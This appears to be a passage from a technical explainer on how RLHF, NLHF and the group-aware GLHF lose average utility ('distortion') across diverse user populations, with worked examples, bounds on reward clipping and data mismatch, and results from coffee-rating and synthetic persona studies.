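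When there is a cycle, NLHF can spread its probability over several responses. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of users and three responses, where each response beats one of the others and loses to the third. With equal groups, NLHF gives each response a third of the time. If the first group makes up 32.3% of users and the other two 33.8% each, NLHF's probabilities shift by about one percentage point at most. RLHF without a KL constraint would give a single response every time, and a slight change in group sizes in the opposite direction would make it switch to another.

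### What NLHF's guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers average utility over the whole population, and a policy can do well on that measure while failing some users completely. In the example, NLHF does far better on average than RLHF, but it almost always gives a, which is worth nothing to the minority. RLHF gives b, the only response the minority values, and almost everyone else gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a diverse population.

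Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured this effect with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, trained several methods on the results, and calculated average utility from the ratings of people outside the training data. They did this for everyone together and for five overlapping groups, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they compared the policy with the best single policy for that group under the same KL cap.

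With NLHF, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for the untrained reference policy, which served all four coffees equally often. NLHF raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several of the groups. These losses are small compared with the theoretical worst cases, even though the simulated users always picked the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β and therefore an infinite F(β). The researchers chose the groups by judgment, partly because their tastes differed from the average, so the figures don't show how badly a typical group would fare.

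Brodkey and colleagues also propose a method, GLHF, that gives different policies to different users. It keeps one policy for each group, serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to, and updates the policies and weights after each comparison. With enough data, it brings every group's distortion to F(β) or less at the same time, even if the groups overlap. In the coffee study, its distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08.

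GLHF requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and it protects only the groups that the developers specify in advance. The number of comparisons it needs is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Protecting the minority in the example, about one user in 2,200, would therefore take many comparisons.

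## Do the conditions for exponential loss hold in practice?

The exponential example depends on a sharp mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Response c, which nearly everyone wants, dominates the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never gives it. Gölz and colleagues point out this mismatch and leave open how much RLHF can lose when the compared responses come from the reference policy (μ = π_ref).

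### Comparisons drawn from the reference policy

Oko and colleagues answered this question at ICML in 2026. They studied a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training the policy, so any reward beyond a set limit is moved back to the limit. When μ = π_ref, the distortion of this method is O(β). The best possible guarantee also grows in proportion to β, so clipped RLHF is worse by at most a constant factor. According to Brodkey and colleagues' summary, the theorem assumes that β is at least 1, that comparisons are unlimited and that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_ref. It therefore doesn't rule out the unbounded loss that can occur when some pairs are far more common than they would be under independent draws.

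When μ and π_ref differ, the loss depends on the size of the mismatch. Suppose that no response is more than e^B times as likely under one distribution as under the other. Distortion is then of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, in a regime of KL regularisation that Oko and colleagues treat as representative. They also prove upper and lower bounds for other strengths of regularisation. Some loss from a mismatch is unavoidable, but they describe it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Because B is a logarithm, it only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, if the largest ratio rises from a thousand to a million. The loss would grow exponentially in β only if B did too.

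The three-response example shows why a match helps. If the comparisons came from its reference policy, nearly all would compare a with b. Response a wins 73% of those at β = 10, so it would get the higher reward, and RLHF would give a. If instead π_ref gave c as often as μ does, the model would already give nearly everyone their favourite response before any preference training.

The linearization lemma yields a weaker guarantee for any population, in a few lines. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its reward, and therefore with its Borda score. This can't lower the policy's average Borda score, which is 1/2 under π_ref when μ = π_ref. The trained policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference policy, and the lemma gives

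$$A(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \le\ F(\beta)\,A(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}).$$

So preference training can't reduce average utility by more than a factor of F(β), which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. In the exponential example, the argument fails at the first step because responses from π_ref win only about 0.04% of their comparisons with responses from μ.

Distortion compares RLHF with the best permitted policy, which is a harder comparison than with the starting point. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also notes, the sizes of the rewards matter under a KL penalty, not just their order. For instance, RLHF divides its permitted divergence differently when the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 than when they are 0, 1 and 10. Clipping limits how much an extreme reward can affect this division.

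Clipping can also help more directly. In the exponential example, the rewards of c, b and a are about 0, −7.60 and −7.96. With a lower limit of −7, a and b would tie, and RLHF would give them equally often. The ratio would then be about 2 instead of 220 when π_ref hardly ever gives c. A lower limit of −10 would change nothing, so the benefit depends on the limit developers choose.

DPO has no separate reward to clip. Its equivalence with RLHF holds for the fitted, unclipped rewards, so that equivalence doesn't extend the O(β) bound for clipped RLHF to DPO. The weaker guarantee above doesn't require clipping and covers DPO under the usual assumption of an unrestricted policy class.

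### How rare the best response has to be

The proof of exponential loss allows the probability ε that the reference policy assigns to c to be as small as necessary. The following table shows how RLHF without clipping performs in the example at less extreme values of ε. The results are calculated from the construction, with β = 10 and a cap of τ = 1.

| Probability that π_ref gives c | Average utility, RLHF | Average utility, best permitted policy | Ratio |
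|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.087 | 0.128 | 1.5 |
| 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.026 | 0.106 | 4.1 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0057 | 0.103 | 18 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.00076 | 0.100 | 131 |
| Limit as ε goes to 0 | 0.00045 | 0.100 | 220 |

Even when the reference policy gives c only about once in 500 million responses, RLHF loses less than a third of the achievable utility. The reward for c is so much higher than the other rewards that RLHF uses most of its permitted divergence to make c more likely. It raises the probability of c to nearly 6%, and c then provides about two thirds of its average utility.

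The ratio gets close to 220 only if RLHF gives c less than about 0.045% of the time, since above that rate c contributes more utility than b does. Always giving b uses 0.69 of the cap of 1. The remaining 0.31 allows a probability of roughly 0.31/log(1/ε) for c, so log(1/ε) has to be above about 680 to keep c that rare. This threshold is proportional to e^β, which is consistent with the βB bound's implication that an exponential loss requires an exponentially large B. But other populations could lose more at the same mismatch.

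### Where real comparisons come from

Developers can make μ equal to π_ref by sampling pairs of responses from the model they are about to train and asking people to compare them. But new comparisons are expensive. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, note that researchers often train reward models on large existing datasets that combine responses from many sources. μ then reflects the models and people that wrote the responses. Even if a dataset matched π_ref when developers collected it, it no longer matches once they reuse it for a newer model.

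At first sight, B could be very large for such data. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 300 tokens is on average half as likely under π_ref as under the model that wrote the response, the log ratio is 300 × log 2, or about 208. At β = 4.6, βB would be nearly 1,000, and a guarantee of that size would be of little use.

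But this overstates the problem, because most responses have many near-equivalents. If every user values two responses equally, both have the same Borda score and get the same reward. RLHF then keeps them in the same proportion as π_ref does, and so does the best permitted policy. We can therefore treat them as a single response, and the log ratio for a group of equivalent responses is never larger than the largest log ratio within it. So even if the model would almost never produce one exact wording of a good answer, this matters little as long as it sometimes writes an equally good one. The probabilities in the table above are for good answers in any wording.

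The danger therefore arises when a model has essentially no chance of giving the kind of response that makes up most of the comparisons. This could happen to a small model if developers train it on comparisons between expert answers to problems it can't solve. Fine-tuning the model on some of those answers first would bring π_ref closer to μ, but it wouldn't help with problems the model still can't solve.

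Developers could also correct for a known mismatch when they fit the rewards. If they weight each comparison between x and y by

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\mu(x)\,\mu(y)},$$

then with unlimited data the rewards come out as if both responses had come from π_ref. In the exponential example, this would give a the higher reward. It would also take an immense amount of data, because comparisons between a and b are extremely rare and would carry nearly all of the weight. For long responses the weights vary wildly, so a few comparisons could dominate the fit.

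The exponential loss also requires a KL constraint or penalty. According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty when training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The distortion bounds don't apply to such training because its rewards come from a verification function rather than users' comparisons.

### How reliably users choose

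The size of an exponential loss also depends on β. For their value of 4.6, Gölz and colleagues assumed a 1% error rate between the best and worst possible responses but did not measure it. If the error rate is q, then β = log((1 − q)/q), and the exponential construction has the following limits:

| Error rate | β | F(β), the best possible guarantee | Ratio for RLHF in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
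| 5% | 2.9 | 1.6 | below 1 (no loss) |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 0.0045% | 10 | 5.0 | 220 |

The last column uses the original minority size, and a smaller minority makes the ratio larger. Each tenfold drop in the error rate multiplies the ratio by somewhat less than ten but adds only about 1.2 to F(β). A modest disagreement about how often users err at the extremes therefore has little effect on the guarantee for NLHF but a large effect on the worst case for RLHF.

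Comparison data put a lower limit on β. Utilities range from 0 to 1, so no user can prefer one response to another by more than 1, and no win rate can exceed σ(β). If a sensible answer beats gibberish in 999 out of 1,000 comparisons, β must be at least 6.9. But this value depends on including the gibberish. If developers leave it out and the remaining responses cover only half the original range of utility, rescaling that range to 0–1 halves β.

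Accidental clicks make β harder to infer from win rates. Suppose that 2% of answers are random. No win rate can then exceed 99%, and the data would be consistent with a β of 4.6 even if users never made a mistake when they were paying attention. The Bradley–Terry model has no such fixed error rate, and errors in it come only from small differences in utility or a low β. The highest win rate in a dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how people choose between responses they care about.

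### Measured distortion

Brodkey and colleagues provide some measurements, though not for RLHF. Besides the coffee study, they studied synthetic ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?". The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer while playing one of sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 simulated respondents. The reference policy and the training comparisons worked as in the coffee study, and the KL cap was 0.5 in both studies.

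The table below gives the average distortion for the worst-off group when respondents always pick the option they rated higher. "Pooled GLHF" uses the same learning procedure as GLHF but treats all users as one group.

| Method | Coffee | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Pooled GLHF | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained reference policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Pooled GLHF does about as badly as NLHF, so the improvement comes from serving groups differently, not from the learning procedure. The reference policy does much worse with the synthetic answers, partly because it gives two factually wrong answers a third of the time. NLHF therefore helps the worst-off group with the synthetic answers, though it didn't with coffee.

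The reliability of the choices had little effect on distortion. With a β of 4, the worst-group distortion of NLHF was 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the synthetic answers, close to the values for perfectly consistent choices. F(β), by contrast, rises from 2.07 at a β of 4 to infinity for perfectly consistent choices, so the worst-case bounds are a poor guide to the distortion in these populations.

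One likely reason is that people in the studies didn't disagree as sharply as the worst cases require. Brodkey and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the amount of disagreement. Let R be the difference between the average utility if every user got their own favourite response and the average utility of the best permitted policy. With unlimited data, NLHF satisfies

$$A(\pi^*)-A(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})\ \le\ \big(F(\beta)-1\big)\,R.$$

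Suppose users' favourites are worth 0.80 on average, the best permitted policy achieves 0.75, and β is 4.6. NLHF then loses at most 0.067, and the upper bound on the ratio is 1.10 instead of 2.34. R is large when users have different favourites, but also when the KL cap rules out a favourite that everyone shares.

Neither study includes RLHF or the Borda rule, so they can't show how RLHF compares with NLHF on real preferences. Their setup would also be easy for RLHF, because the comparisons for NLHF were between pairs chosen uniformly at random and the reference policy was uniform too, so μ and π_ref matched. An experiment on the exponential loss would need comparisons from one source and a reference policy from another. It would also need direct ratings of the responses, since comparisons alone don't determine average utility.

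### Prompts, β and personalisation

The theoretical model treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited comparisons for it. In a real dataset, most prompts have very few comparisons, so the reward model has to infer people's preferences from similar prompts. If it treats two prompts as alike, it effectively merges the users who send them, even when the two groups want different answers. Gölz and colleagues leave this generalisation problem to future work. Generalisation errors could add to distortion, and none of the bounds above limit them.

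The bounds also assume that all users have the same β. Suppose some users read carefully and have a β of 10, while others skim and have a β of 2. Both groups have preferences of strength 0.2, but in opposite directions. The careful users pick their preferred response 88% of the time, and those who skim pick theirs 60% of the time. The careful group can therefore win the overall vote with only 21% of the users. The formulas treat a user who skims the same as one with weaker preferences, so a method that uses them to maximise average utility would give less weight to the interests of users who skim.

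Finally, the benchmark is a single policy for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user, where one type values only the first response and the other values only the second. No single policy can achieve an average utility above 0.5. A model that knows each user's type can give everyone the response they want, for an average utility of 1 and a distortion of 0.5. Chatbots that remember their users can therefore achieve a distortion below 1.
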